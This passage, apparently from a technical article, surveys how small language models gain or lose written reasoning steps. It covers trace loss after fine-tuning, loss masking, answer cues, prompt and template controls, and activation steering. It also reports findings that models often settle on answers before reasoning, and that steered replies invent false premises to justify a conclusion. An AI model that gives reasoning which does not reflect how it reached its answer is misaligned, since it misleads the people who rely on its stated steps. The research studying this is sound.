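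Anyone who trains a reasoning model on such data has to decide how to represent the missing trace. By default, Qwen3-8B uses an empty trace, while the other three models leave out the tags altogether. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the example replies. With an empty trace, these tokens include a closing tag immediately after the opening one. Without tags, they include the first word of the explanation where a trace would normally begin. Either way, the model can learn to skip the trace while it learns chemistry.

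In the table, the first number in each cell is the valid reasoning rate and the second is accuracy over all replies, both in percent. The last two columns give the results at the end of training.

| Model | Questions | Before training | Trained without tags | Trained with empty traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 73.0 / 28.9 | 0.0 / 52.3 | 0.0 / 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 98.4 / 95.3 | 96.3 / 96.3 | 60.2 / 79.5 |
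| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 83.6 / 23.8 | 59.2 / 19.9 | 61.5 / 22.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GSM8K | 99.6 / 96.5 | 44.9 / 41.4 | 79.7 / 74.8 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 57.4 / 32.4 | 0.2 / 54.5 | 70.9 / 43.2 |
| Llama-R1-8B | GSM8K | 93.8 / 85.9 | 58.6 / 69.9 | 100.0 / 70.1 |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 73.0 / 34.0 | 0.0 / 53.5 | 0.0 / 51.4 |
| Nemotron-7B | GSM8K | 100.0 / 94.5 | 99.4 / 92.4 | 99.8 / 93.0 |

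Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B quickly stopped writing valid traces for chemistry in both formats, while their accuracy rose to 50–57%. With empty traces, only about 10% of Qwen3-8B's chemistry replies had valid reasoning after 400 steps, and none did after 700.

The training was a partial success, though it would look like a complete one from the chemistry scores alone. Before training, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B each left 27% of their chemistry traces unfinished and so gave no usable answer. After training, every reply reached one. Accuracy also rose above the models' earlier accuracy on valid traces, which was 39.6% for Qwen3-8B and 46.5% for Nemotron-7B. The models may also have kept reasoning outside the trace, since the training answers began with an explanation.

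Neither training format was safe for all models. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B kept its traces when trained without tags but lost many when trained with empty traces, while Olmo-3-7B and Llama-R1-8B did better with empty traces. The default format did more harm in all three models. Qwen3-8B may have lost traces because the Qwen Team had already taught it to treat an empty trace as the sign of its no-reasoning mode, but Twist and colleagues did not test this.

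The effect also occurs in other subjects and at other model sizes. Qwen3-14B lost its reasoning traces in chemistry in the same way. Qwen3-8B also lost traces when the researchers trained it on mathematics or code examples with empty traces. The loss was usually most severe in the subject of the training data. Smaller training updates delayed the loss, but the models learned less chemistry.

### The cost of the lost traces

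On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B trained with empty traces solved about 80% of the problems. About 60% of its replies had a valid trace, and 98% of those were correct. If $x$ is the accuracy of the remaining 40%, then

$$0.80 = 0.60 \times 0.98 + 0.40\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \approx 0.53.$$

(With the unrounded figures, $x$ is 0.51.) This figure combines two very different kinds of reply: those with empty traces, which made up 21.7% of all replies, and truncated ones, which made up 18.2%. Truncated replies contain no usable answer, so all the correct answers in this combined group, about 20.3% of all replies, must have come from replies with empty traces. Roughly 93% of the replies with empty traces were therefore correct, so the low value of $x$ does not show that skipping the trace nearly halves the model's accuracy.

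Accuracy therefore fell mainly because the model did not finish traces it had started. Truncated replies rose by 16.6 points during training, and accuracy fell by 15.8. Skipping the trace reduced accuracy only slightly on these problems, perhaps because the model worked them out in its response or skipped the trace mainly on easy ones.

A model can also keep writing traces and still get worse. After training with empty traces, Llama-R1-8B wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%.

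The reasoning traces that Qwen3-8B still wrote after training were about as good as those it wrote before. GPT-5-mini judged 92% of a sample correct, down from 94%. The model could still write a sound trace for grade-school arithmetic, but it had become less likely to start or finish one. A prompt or internal steering might be able to correct that kind of failure.

### Loss masking and teacher traces

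Twist and colleagues tried to prevent the damage during training in two ways. The first is loss masking. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss, which is large when the model gives the tokens of the example a low probability:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Here $y_t$ is token $t$ of the training example and $m_t$ is normally 1. To mask a token, the trainer sets $m_t$ to 0, so the token stays in the model's input but the model isn't trained to predict it. Twist and colleagues used examples with empty traces and masked either the trace alone or both the prompt and the trace. The model then learns the answer without learning to leave the trace empty.

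The second remedy is to supply the missing traces. The teacher, GPT-5-mini, received each question with its correct answer and wrote a short summary of the steps between them. This produced a usable trace for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples, and the rest stayed in the model's default format. The cells again give the valid reasoning rate and accuracy.

| Model | Questions | Trace masked | Prompt and trace masked | Teacher traces |
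|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 81.4 / 42.8 | 83.0 / 45.1 | 99.2 / 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 99.8 / 96.5 | 99.6 / 96.5 | 99.6 / 96.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 61.9 / 20.7 | 71.3 / 31.8 | 23.6 / 10.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GSM8K | 69.3 / 64.8 | 52.5 / 49.8 | 21.9 / 21.1 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 61.7 / 41.8 | 53.7 / 38.9 | 98.2 / 55.3 |
| Llama-R1-8B | GSM8K | 100.0 / 71.7 | 99.0 / 77.5 | 100.0 / 68.4 |
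| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 75.4 / 44.3 | 82.0 / 50.0 | 97.9 / 44.7 |
| Nemotron-7B | GSM8K | 100.0 / 94.7 | 100.0 / 92.6 | 100.0 / 92.8 |

Masking also provides further evidence that the empty traces caused the collapse. The examples contained the same text as before, and the researchers changed only which tokens counted towards the loss. This raised Qwen3-8B's valid reasoning rate on chemistry from 0% to more than 80%. However, its chemistry accuracy was lower with masking (43–45%) than without (52–54%). Part of the difference comes from truncation, which returned along with the traces and affected 16–18% of the chemistry replies.

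Teacher traces preserved the reasoning format best for three of the models, but Olmo-3-7B's valid reasoning rate on GSM8K fell to 22%. Unlike the other models, Olmo-3-7B fails because it doesn't finish its traces. It nearly always starts one, since its chat template supplies the opening tag. Masking removes the reward for an empty trace but doesn't train the model to close a full one.

The teacher traces did contain closing tags, which makes their failure harder to explain. In the run that Twist and colleagues examined, 78.9% of the GSM8K traces were truncated, but none of the replies had reached the token limit, so a low limit cannot be the reason on that benchmark. The model had ended its replies in the middle of the trace. On chemistry, 77.7% of the traces were truncated and only 12.1% of the replies reached the limit. The researchers suggest that the reinforcement learning in Olmo-3-7B's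 original training may interact badly with later fine-tuning on examples, but their experiments do not establish this.

Both remedies require control over the training, so they do not help a person who downloads a model that has already lost its traces.

### Cues that call for an answer

A prompt can ask for reasoning and still contain a phrase that encourages an immediate answer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested such a phrase on 13 models in *Fragile Thoughts*. They gave each model the first part of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem and asked it to continue. In the skipped-steps version, they removed some of the steps and added "Therefore, the answer is:".

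In one problem, a man who weighs 250 pounds has a weight bench that can hold 1,000 pounds. He wants to stay 20% below the limit and needs to know how much weight he can put on the bar. The shortened solution calculates that 20% of 1,000 is 200, and the cue comes immediately after. A model that completes the sentence with a number has to do the two remaining subtractions at once (1,000 − 200 = 800 and 800 − 250 = 550).

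| Model | Correct after the intact partial solution (%) | Correct after skipped steps and the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 78 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 89 |
| Ministral 8B | 96 | 86 |

The models known to be larger than these lost at most one point. In one example, Ministral 3B guessed 17, while Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the missing steps before answering. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that small models depend more on having the steps spelled out. But the loss does not closely track size: Gemma 3 4B lost nothing, while the larger Ministral 8B lost 10 points. Each test had 100 problems, so the 15-point drop for Ministral 3B is statistically reliable, the 10-point drop for Ministral 8B is less certain, and the 3-point drop for Llama could easily be chance.

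The test removes steps and adds a cue at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop. The researchers also scored only the final answers and did not count how many replies contained reasoning. It is therefore reasonable to infer that an answer cue makes small models skip their steps, but the experiment does not isolate that effect. Prompt writers still have some reason to be careful, since many templates end in such a cue. Farajidizaji and Raina's, for example, end with "Answer:".

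### Answers available before the first step

A model might also leave out steps because it does not need them. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for signs that models have an answer before they start to reason. They tested two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The four tasks had yes/no answers and required the models to spot anachronisms, draw conclusions about the order of objects, judge whether an action is socially acceptable and judge whether a statement about sports is plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

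The researchers recorded the hidden state at the final colon, before the model had written anything. From 500 training questions per task, they computed the average hidden state for questions that the model went on to answer with yes, and the average for those it answered with no. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of hidden states:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

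To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely its hidden state pointed along $w$. A simple detector like this is called a probe. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random yes case gets a higher value than a random no case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

They also tested whether each model needed the steps it wrote. For each model and task, they took 50 correct replies and replaced the steps with an ellipsis, followed by the phrase that introduces the answer. In a second version, they replaced the steps with similar ones containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

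| Task | AUC of the probe | Change in accuracy with a chain of thought (points) | Answers changed when steps removed (%) | Answers changed by wrong steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10.4 to +11.8 | 2 to 14 | 52 to 78 |
| Social judgement | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0 to 2 | 10 to 38 |
| Sports | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7.4 to +11.2 | 10 to 52 | 16 to 54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0 to 20 | 18 to 40 |

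On questions about anachronisms and social judgement, the probe predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, and removing the steps rarely changed them. But wrong steps overturned more than half of the correct answers about anachronisms, so it appears that later text can override an early answer.

The probes were weakest on logical deduction, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer while writing, yet removing the steps changed at most a fifth of the answers. The two tests measure slightly different things. The model still processes a few more tokens after the ellipsis before it must choose, so it can give the same answer without the steps even if it did not yet have that answer at the colon.

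### Steering the early answer

A probe can predict an answer from information that the model never uses. Cox and colleagues therefore used $w$ as a steering vector. At the layer with the best probe, they added it to the hidden state $h_t$ of every token after the prompt:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \alpha w.$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ ranged from −20 (towards no) to 20 (towards yes), with a narrower range if the replies became unreadable sooner. Random vectors of the same length, at right angles to $w$, served as a comparison. They changed up to about half of the answers, as random guessing would on a yes/no task. Steering along $w$ changed more answers than the random vectors did, and the difference was clearest in the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models, which the random vectors disturbed less.

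In some steered replies, the steps changed to fit the new answer. One model justified a wrong answer about sports by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other replies, the steps stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted them. GPT-5-mini classified the steered replies that had ended in a wrong answer, and Cox and colleagues had it classify 200 of them again to check its consistency. In the first round, it classified 47 of these 200 as having a false premise from which the conclusion followed, 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that did not follow, 108 as having both faults, and five as sound. The direction does carry information about the answer, but more than half of the sampled replies were incoherent, so part of the effect may be general damage to the model's reasoning.

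Cox and colleagues also point out that they steered every token of the reply, including the final answer, so the vector may have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" at the end without changing any earlier commitment. To test whether steering changes an earlier commitment, one would have to stop it before the answer begins.

### Early answers and skipped steps

These results apply to short yes/no questions, and written steps clearly matter more in arithmetic. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal put one wrong calculation into a partial GSM8K solution, the accuracy of Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and that of Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%. Small models often carried the wrong number through to the end, which could not have happened if their answers had been fixed beforehand and the steps had no effect. Most of the larger models lost less than 10 points, in some cases because they corrected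 the error.

Reasoning models may also rely more on their traces. Cox and colleagues repeated the probe and steering tests on GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering along $w$ changed only slightly more answers than steering along random vectors. They suspect that such models compute most of the answer while writing the trace, but results from one model are not enough to confirm this.

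A model may skip its steps because it has already settled on an answer, but this is still a conjecture. Cox and colleagues argue that a model with limited computing time gains little from re-deriving an answer it is already confident in, so training may favour shorter reasoning in such cases. This would fit Qwen3-4B's tendency to answer yes/no questions directly. But the yes/no format may itself prompt a one-word reply, regardless of what the model has already computed. A direct test would use prompts that the model sometimes answers with steps and sometimes without, and check whether the probe gives a more decided value before the replies that skip them.

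## Controlling reasoning through the prompt

A user who wants written steps from a small model can change its input text in five ways: ask for steps, require an output format with a place for them, show worked examples, turn on the model's reasoning mode, or write the opening of its reply (a prefill). It makes sense to try them in that order. A request takes seconds to write and works with any chat model, while a reasoning mode can make every reply many times longer, and a prefill requires software that lets the user write in the model's turn. Most of the computation usually goes into generating the steps, since a few words of instruction can lead to thousands of tokens of reasoning.

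### Requests, formats and worked examples

Qwen introduced the Qwen3.5 family in February 2026. Its documentation for the 0.8-billion-parameter model recommends this request for mathematics problems: "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}." The request adds about 20 tokens to the prompt, and the box makes the answer easy for a program to find. If the request fails, the model gives only a number in a box, perhaps after restating the question. Ariel and colleagues found that wording can matter a great deal, so trying several versions on a few dozen questions is worthwhile.

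A required format makes missing steps easier to detect. One prompt in *ReasonIF* requires the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. A developer can do the same in JSON, a text format made of named fields. For the cafeteria problem, the first field would hold "23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9" and the second would hold 9. The steps have to come first because the model writes the fields in order and cannot use steps it has not yet written. The labels add perhaps 10 to 30 tokens to each reply. When this method fails, the steps field is empty or repeats the answer. A program can catch an empty field, but a person has to check whether a filled one contains actual steps.

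Some common answer formats leave no room for reasoning steps. For multiple-choice questions, Qwen recommends a JSON structure whose only field is the letter of the chosen option. This is harmless in reasoning mode, where the model writes its steps in the trace, but with that mode off, it may encourage the model to answer immediately.

Worked examples can get a model to reason by showing it what to write instead of describing it. They suit base models, which may not follow a request. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* used them to test the Qwen3 base models. Four worked arithmetic problems add several hundred tokens to every prompt, although a model reads tokens much faster than it writes them. Examples that give only the answers can almost stop a model from reasoning. Even good worked examples can fail if the model copies their layout without doing the calculation.

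### The reasoning switch

If a model has a built-in reasoning mode, a developer should first check whether it is on. In Qwen3.5, the default depends on the model's size. The mode is off in the 0.8-billion-parameter model and, according to separate Qwen documentation, in the 2-billion-parameter model. It is on in the 9-billion-parameter model, according to the hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the documentation. A developer who replaces the 9B model with the 2B model to save memory will therefore stop getting reasoning traces, and could mistake this change in default for collapsed reasoning.

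To turn the mode on, the developer sets the `enable_thinking` parameter to true in the request. Qwen3 users could also type a command such as /think in their message. Qwen3.5 does not officially support this command, so a prompt written for Qwen3 may no longer produce a trace. Qwen has since released newer open models, but the first from the Qwen4 series has 35 billion parameters, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (4 December 2026).

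Qwen's own tests compare the two modes. The scores are percentages.

| Test | 0.8B, mode off | 0.8B, mode on | 2B, mode off | 2B, mode on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult general knowledge) | 29.7 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 66.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 48.5 | 59.5 | 69.2 | 79.6 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 16.9 | 21.3 | 30.4 | 37.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 52.1 | 44.0 | 61.2 | 78.6 |

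Reasoning mode raised both models' scores on all the knowledge tests. On IFEval, it raised the 2B model's score by 17 points but lowered the 0.8B model's by 8. Results on this benchmark seem to depend on the test setup. Qwen reports that reasoning mode raised the older Qwen3-1.7B's score from 68.2% to 72.5%, whereas Senthil Kumar found that it lowered the same model's score. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which tests 15 models, also finds that reasoning can make them worse at following instructions. The models paid less attention to the instructions in the prompt when they reasoned first. The remedy that helped most consistently was using a classifier to choose, for each prompt, whether the model should reason.

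The main drawback of the switch is the length of the trace. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most questions and 81,920 for competition problems. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) reports that a larger model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning for 3,223 tokens of output when asked to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Under an earlier limit of 8,192 tokens for the prompt and reply together, the model used all of them on reasoning, even for mundane problems. Traces do not build up over a conversation, because Qwen's chat template removes old ones before each new turn.

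Turning on reasoning in very small models often fails because the model repeats itself. Qwen warns that the 0.8B model is more likely than its other Qwen3.5 models to get stuck in a loop and never finish its reasoning trace. This may explain why the model scores 11.9% in reasoning mode on GPQA, a four-option science test on which guessing would score 25%. Qwen suggests monitoring the output as it arrives and stopping any reply that loops. A developer can also raise the presence penalty, a setting that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, but too high a penalty can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse.

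In Google's Gemma 4 models, the developer instead turns reasoning on by adding a special token to the system instruction, the text that comes before the conversation. According to *Thinking mode in Gemma*, leaving this token out turns reasoning off in the two smallest models, E2B and E4B. For models with 12 billion parameters or more, the template also prefills an empty trace when reasoning is off. *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* explains that Google added the empty trace to suppress the "ghost" traces that larger models sometimes start even with reasoning off.

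### Writing the start of the reply

Users can also write their own prefills. To make a model reason, they can supply the tag that opens the trace, or an opening such as "The cafeteria starts with 23 apples. First,". This adds only a few tokens. The model only has to continue the text rather than follow an instruction, which may help with small models that follow instructions poorly.

Qwen uses this method in a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that always reasons. Qwen's *Correct model card* explains that the template supplies the opening tag "to enforce model thinking", so the model's own output normally contains only the closing tag.

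A prefill guarantees only the words the user wrote. The model can leave the rest of the trace empty, or it can start reasoning and never finish, as Olmo-3-7B often did after fine-tuning. Prefills meant to prevent reasoning can also fail, as Lei and colleagues found with Qwen3-4B.

A prefill can also interfere with the switch. *Fix missing thinking channel in Gemma 4 chat template when using continue_final_message*, a report about the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, points out that the template adds the empty trace only when it opens a new turn for the model. If the user has already started that turn, the template omits the trace, and the model may reason even with the setting off. The safest check is to print the full text that the model receives, with the template applied.

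### A request that helps some models and harms others

A model's answers may get worse even when it complies with a request to reason in steps. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, tested this on models that write code. They placed the comment "# Think step by step before implementing" before each problem and compared the results with those from the problem alone. Every model used greedy decoding and could write at most 512 tokens. A program then ran the code against the tests.

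The main comparison used Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems.

| Model | Parameters | Solved without the comment (%) | Solved with it (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 1.5 billion | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 7 billion | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| Instruction-tuned | 14 billion | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 |
| Base | 1.5 billion | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 |
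| Base | 7 billion | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 |
| Base | 14 billion | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 |

The comment lowered the smallest instruction-tuned model's score and had no statistically reliable effect on the two larger ones. It raised the scores of all three base models, and the largest gained most. The 1.5-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern on two other benchmarks, but more weakly. On MBPP, a set of 500 simpler problems, the instruction-tuned model lost 3.6 points and the base model gained 4.0. On 381 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, the instruction-tuned model lost 2.6 points, which could be due to chance, and the base model gained 3.4.

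Results differed in other model families. The comment had no reliable effect on either version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and it lowered the CodeLlama-7B base model's HumanEval score from 31.1% to 24.4%. So neither size nor instruction tuning is enough to predict whether asking for steps will help. Ghoshal and colleagues attribute the reversal in Qwen to instruction tuning, but the instruction-tuned models also received their prompts in a chat template, while the base models received raw text.

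The researchers also tried ten other comments. The table shows some results for the two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models on half of HumanEval (82 problems).

| Comment before the problem | Instruction-tuned: solved (%) | Base: solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 4.9 |
| Think step by step before implementing | 34.1 | 15.9 |
| Plan your solution before coding | 48.8 | 11.0 |
| Break this problem into sub-problems | 43.9 | 8.5 |
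| As an expert Python programmer | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| Use type hints throughout | 53.7 | 22.0 |

Asking the instruction-tuned model to plan did no harm, so the problem may be the wording "think step by step" rather than requests for reasoning in general. The base model gained even more from a comment about type hints, which label the kind of data a function takes and returns, so its improvement may not come from reasoning. Without a comment, nearly half of its replies ran out of tokens before completing a program, and almost any comment seems to have helped.

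### Truncation explains only part of the loss

Reasoning steps take up tokens, so a model limited to 512 tokens may run out before it finishes the code. To see how much this mattered, Ghoshal and colleagues recorded the length of every HumanEval reply from the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. They counted a reply as truncated if it reached the limit without a complete block of code.

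With the comment, the average reply grew from 227 to 339 tokens, and the share of truncated replies rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. Every truncated reply failed, but accuracy also fell among the complete replies, from 66.7% to 52.3%.

If $t$ is the share of truncated replies and $p$ is the accuracy of the complete ones, then overall accuracy is $(1-t)\,p$, which gives

$$0.988 \times 66.7\% \approx 66\% \quad\text{without the comment}, \qquad 0.909 \times 52.3\% \approx 48\% \quad\text{with it}.$$

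The extra truncation accounts for about 5 points of this 18-point gap (7.9% more replies were truncated, at an accuracy of 66.7%), and worse code in complete replies accounts for the other 13. The gap is slightly larger than the 15.2 points in the main results, so the length measurements probably come from a separate run. Ghoshal and colleagues themselves attribute about a third of the loss to truncation.

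The two groups of complete replies do not cover exactly the same problems, because the comment pushed more replies over the token limit. If the excluded problems were mostly hard, leaving them out would have raised the accuracy of the rest, so the true loss may be larger than 14.4 points. A higher token limit would therefore recover only the smaller part of the lost accuracy.

The reason for the larger part is unclear. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned model treats the comment as an order to explain itself, and that the explanation interferes with the code. They counted tokens but did not classify the extra text, so we don't know how much of it was reasoning.

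Reply lengths for other models fit the idea that the comment matters most when it changes how the model writes. The comment added only two tokens to the average reply of the instruction-tuned DeepSeek model, whose accuracy barely changed. It shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen base model's replies from 317 to 253 tokens and reduced the share cut off at the length limit from 48.2% to 38.4%. When the 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model reached the limit with the comment, 71.7% of those replies already contained a complete block of code, so being cut off did less harm.

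### Choosing a prompt from hidden states

A request might fail because the model never registers it. To check for this, Ghoshal and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of the four small Qwen and DeepSeek models. The probe takes the hidden state $h_l$ of the prompt's last token at layer $l$ and estimates the probability that the prompt included the step-by-step comment:

$$P(\text{comment} \mid h_l) = \sigma(W_l \cdot h_l + b_l).$$

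Training sets the weights $W_l$ and the constant $b_l$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. In all four models, the probes were more than 90% accurate by the first layer and reached 100% accuracy within the first 10–15% of the layers. This was true whether the comment helped the model, harmed it or made no difference.

The high accuracy is not surprising, since the two prompts always differ by the same line of text. The researchers also trained these probes on all the problems from HumanEval and MBPP, which makes a good fit easier. But the result does show that a request can be detectable in the hidden states without producing a useful response. If a small model leaves out its steps, detecting the request with a probe will not explain why.

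Ghoshal and colleagues then used hidden states to choose a prompt for each problem. Their router works as follows:

1. Run all 12 prompts (the bare problem and 11 comments) on half of the problems and record which ones lead to working code.
2. For each of these problems, take the hidden state at the last token of the bare prompt, about an eighth of the way through the layers.
3. Train a small neural network to predict from this hidden state which of the 12 prompts will succeed.
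4. For a new problem, process the bare prompt once, pick the prompt with the highest predicted score and generate the reply with it.

The extra pass took 84 milliseconds on Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model, while writing a reply took about 2.6 seconds. The router reads the model's internal representations but does not change them, so it still controls reasoning through the prompt.

On the other half of HumanEval, the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 53.7% with the router, compared with 47.6% with no comment and 34.1% with the step-by-step comment. Always using the best single comment gave 56.1%, and a perfect choice for every problem would have given 78.0%. Across four models and two benchmarks, the router reliably beat the step-by-step comment in one of eight cases. It scored below the best single prompt in all eight, but only one of those differences was statistically reliable.

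That comparison slightly favors the single prompt, because the researchers used the test results to identify the best one. But training the router requires running all 12 prompts on problems with known answers, and those runs also show which prompt works best on average. Until a router can outperform that prompt, choosing one good prompt for each model is simpler and probably about as accurate.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

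Users may also want to control how a model reasons, such as the language or format it uses. *ReasonIF* measures how often reasoning models follow such instructions. Its 300 prompts each combine a question with one of six instructions: use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set phrase, write in JSON, use only capital letters, or avoid commas. Six open models answered each question twice. The instruction applied first to the trace, then to reasoning in the main response. The smallest model has 14 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about small models.

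On average, the models complied in 15.6% of their traces and 57.3% of their main responses. None wrote a trace in JSON or entirely in capitals. They did best on language, where every model scored above 27% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100%. However, 14 of the 52 language instructions (27%) asked for English, which many models would have used anyway. Some compliance with the word limits is also likely by chance, because the researchers set the limits so that about a fifth of traces would be short enough without any instruction.

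Compliance tended to be lower on benchmarks that were harder for the models. Telling a model that its trace had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. Someone who needs the steps in a particular format is therefore better off requesting them in the main response than in the trace.

Fine-tuning improves compliance somewhat. *ReasonIF* reports that fine-tuning on 238 examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With 715 more examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

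In an April 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Nishimura-Gasparian tested whether such training carries over to new instructions. The experiments covered Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and two GPT-OSS models. Nishimura-Gasparian edited reasoning traces that each model had written without special instructions so that they complied with a *ReasonIF* instruction, then trained the model on the edited traces. After training on 240 examples, average compliance on a separate set of tests called CoTControl rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The GPT-OSS models gained more than the Qwen models. Excluding the one instruction that closely matched the training data reduced the average gain from 5.9 to 5.0 points.

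Larger models tended to comply more often, and the GPT-OSS models complied less often at higher reasoning-effort settings. Less precise instructions can have some effect without any training. Google found that telling Gemma 4 to think at a low depth shortened its traces by about 20%.

Compliance does not measure the quality of the reasoning. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples, the instruction was to write "meow" between words. The original GPT-OSS-120B considered doing so but never started. The fine-tuned version complied, but its trace contained no coherent reasoning.

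## Adding a steering vector to the hidden state

Activation steering changes a model's hidden states directly rather than through a prompt. A researcher measures how the hidden states differ between prompts that ask for reasoning and prompts that ask for an immediate answer, then adds that difference to the hidden states while the model answers a new question. The simplest version, called difference of means, subtracts the average hidden state for one set of prompts from the average for the other. Cox and colleagues built their yes/no direction this way.

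### From paired prompts to a vector

1. Write each of $N$ training questions in two versions, one with a chain-of-thought prompt and one with a direct prompt. Keep everything else the same.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the hidden state $h_l$ at a chosen layer $l$, either at the last token of the prompt or averaged over many tokens.
3. Subtract the direct state from the reasoning state for each question, and average the differences:

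$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_l(q_i^{\text{steps}}) - h_l(q_i^{\text{direct}})\Big).$$

4. While the model answers a new question, add the vector at the same layer, multiplied by a steering strength $c$:

$$\tilde h_l = h_l + c\,v_l.$$

5. Try several layers and strengths on held-out questions, which appear neither in the training set nor in the final test, and keep the best combination.

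In step 5, it makes sense to count how many replies contain reasoning as well as how many are correct.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, such as the topic of the question, but keeps every consistent difference between them, including differences unrelated to reasoning. For example, if the chain-of-thought instruction is always longer, the vector may partly encode length.

### An example with two numbers

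Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two training questions give the states (3,1) and (5,3) with the chain-of-thought prompt, and (1,1) and (1,3) with the direct prompt. The differences are (2,0) and (4,0), and the steering vector is their average, (3,0). The second number depends on the question but not on the prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction.

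A new question puts the model in the state (1,2), which happens to be the average of the two direct states. Adding the vector at two strengths gives

$$(1,2) + 0.5\,(3,0) = (2.5,\,2), \qquad (1,2) + 4\,(3,0) = (13,\,2).$$

The first result is halfway between the average direct state (1,2) and the average reasoning state (4,2). A strength of 1 would give exactly the average reasoning state. The second result is far outside the observed range, because its first number is 13 and the first numbers in the four recorded states range from 1 to 5.

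The later layers learned to process hidden states like the recorded ones, so they may not handle a value of 13 sensibly. The model is more likely to repeat itself or write nonsense than to reason four times as carefully. Anyone who raises the strength therefore has to test the model for damage as well as for reasoning.

### Steering against a chain-of-thought prompt

In *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Viteri (2024) applied this method to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models about 300 questions from GSM8K, MMLU and a small version of BIG-Bench, with instructions either to think step by step or to answer immediately without elaboration. They averaged the hidden states over all token positions.

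They tried two ways of adding the vector. Continuous injection adds it at every generated token with a low strength. Single injection adds it once, while the model processes the prompt, with a much higher strength. The single push can still affect the whole reply through the key-value cache. A search over settings led to these choices:

| Model | Continuous injection | Single injection |
|---|---|---|
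| Llama 3 8B | layer 13, $c = 1$ | layer 16, $c = 20$ |
| Mistral 7B | layer 10, $c = 0.5$ | layer 15, $c = 10$ |

A strength of 20 is less extreme than it sounds if the vector is short compared with the hidden states. For the same reason, strengths from different studies are not comparable. The next table gives accuracy in percent. ARC is a set of school science questions, and the SAT questions come from the math section of the American college admission test.

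| Model | Method | GSM8K | MMLU | ARC | SAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Chain-of-thought prompt | 73.9 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Single injection | 79.2 | 64.2 | 81.2 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Continuous injection | 78.3 | 64.5 | 80.5 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Chain-of-thought prompt | 50.7 | 49.0 | 60.8 | 40.0 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Single injection | 51.4 | 48.2 | 66.6 | 38.7 | 51.2 |
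| Mistral 7B | Continuous injection | 48.2 | 52.3 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 51.4 |

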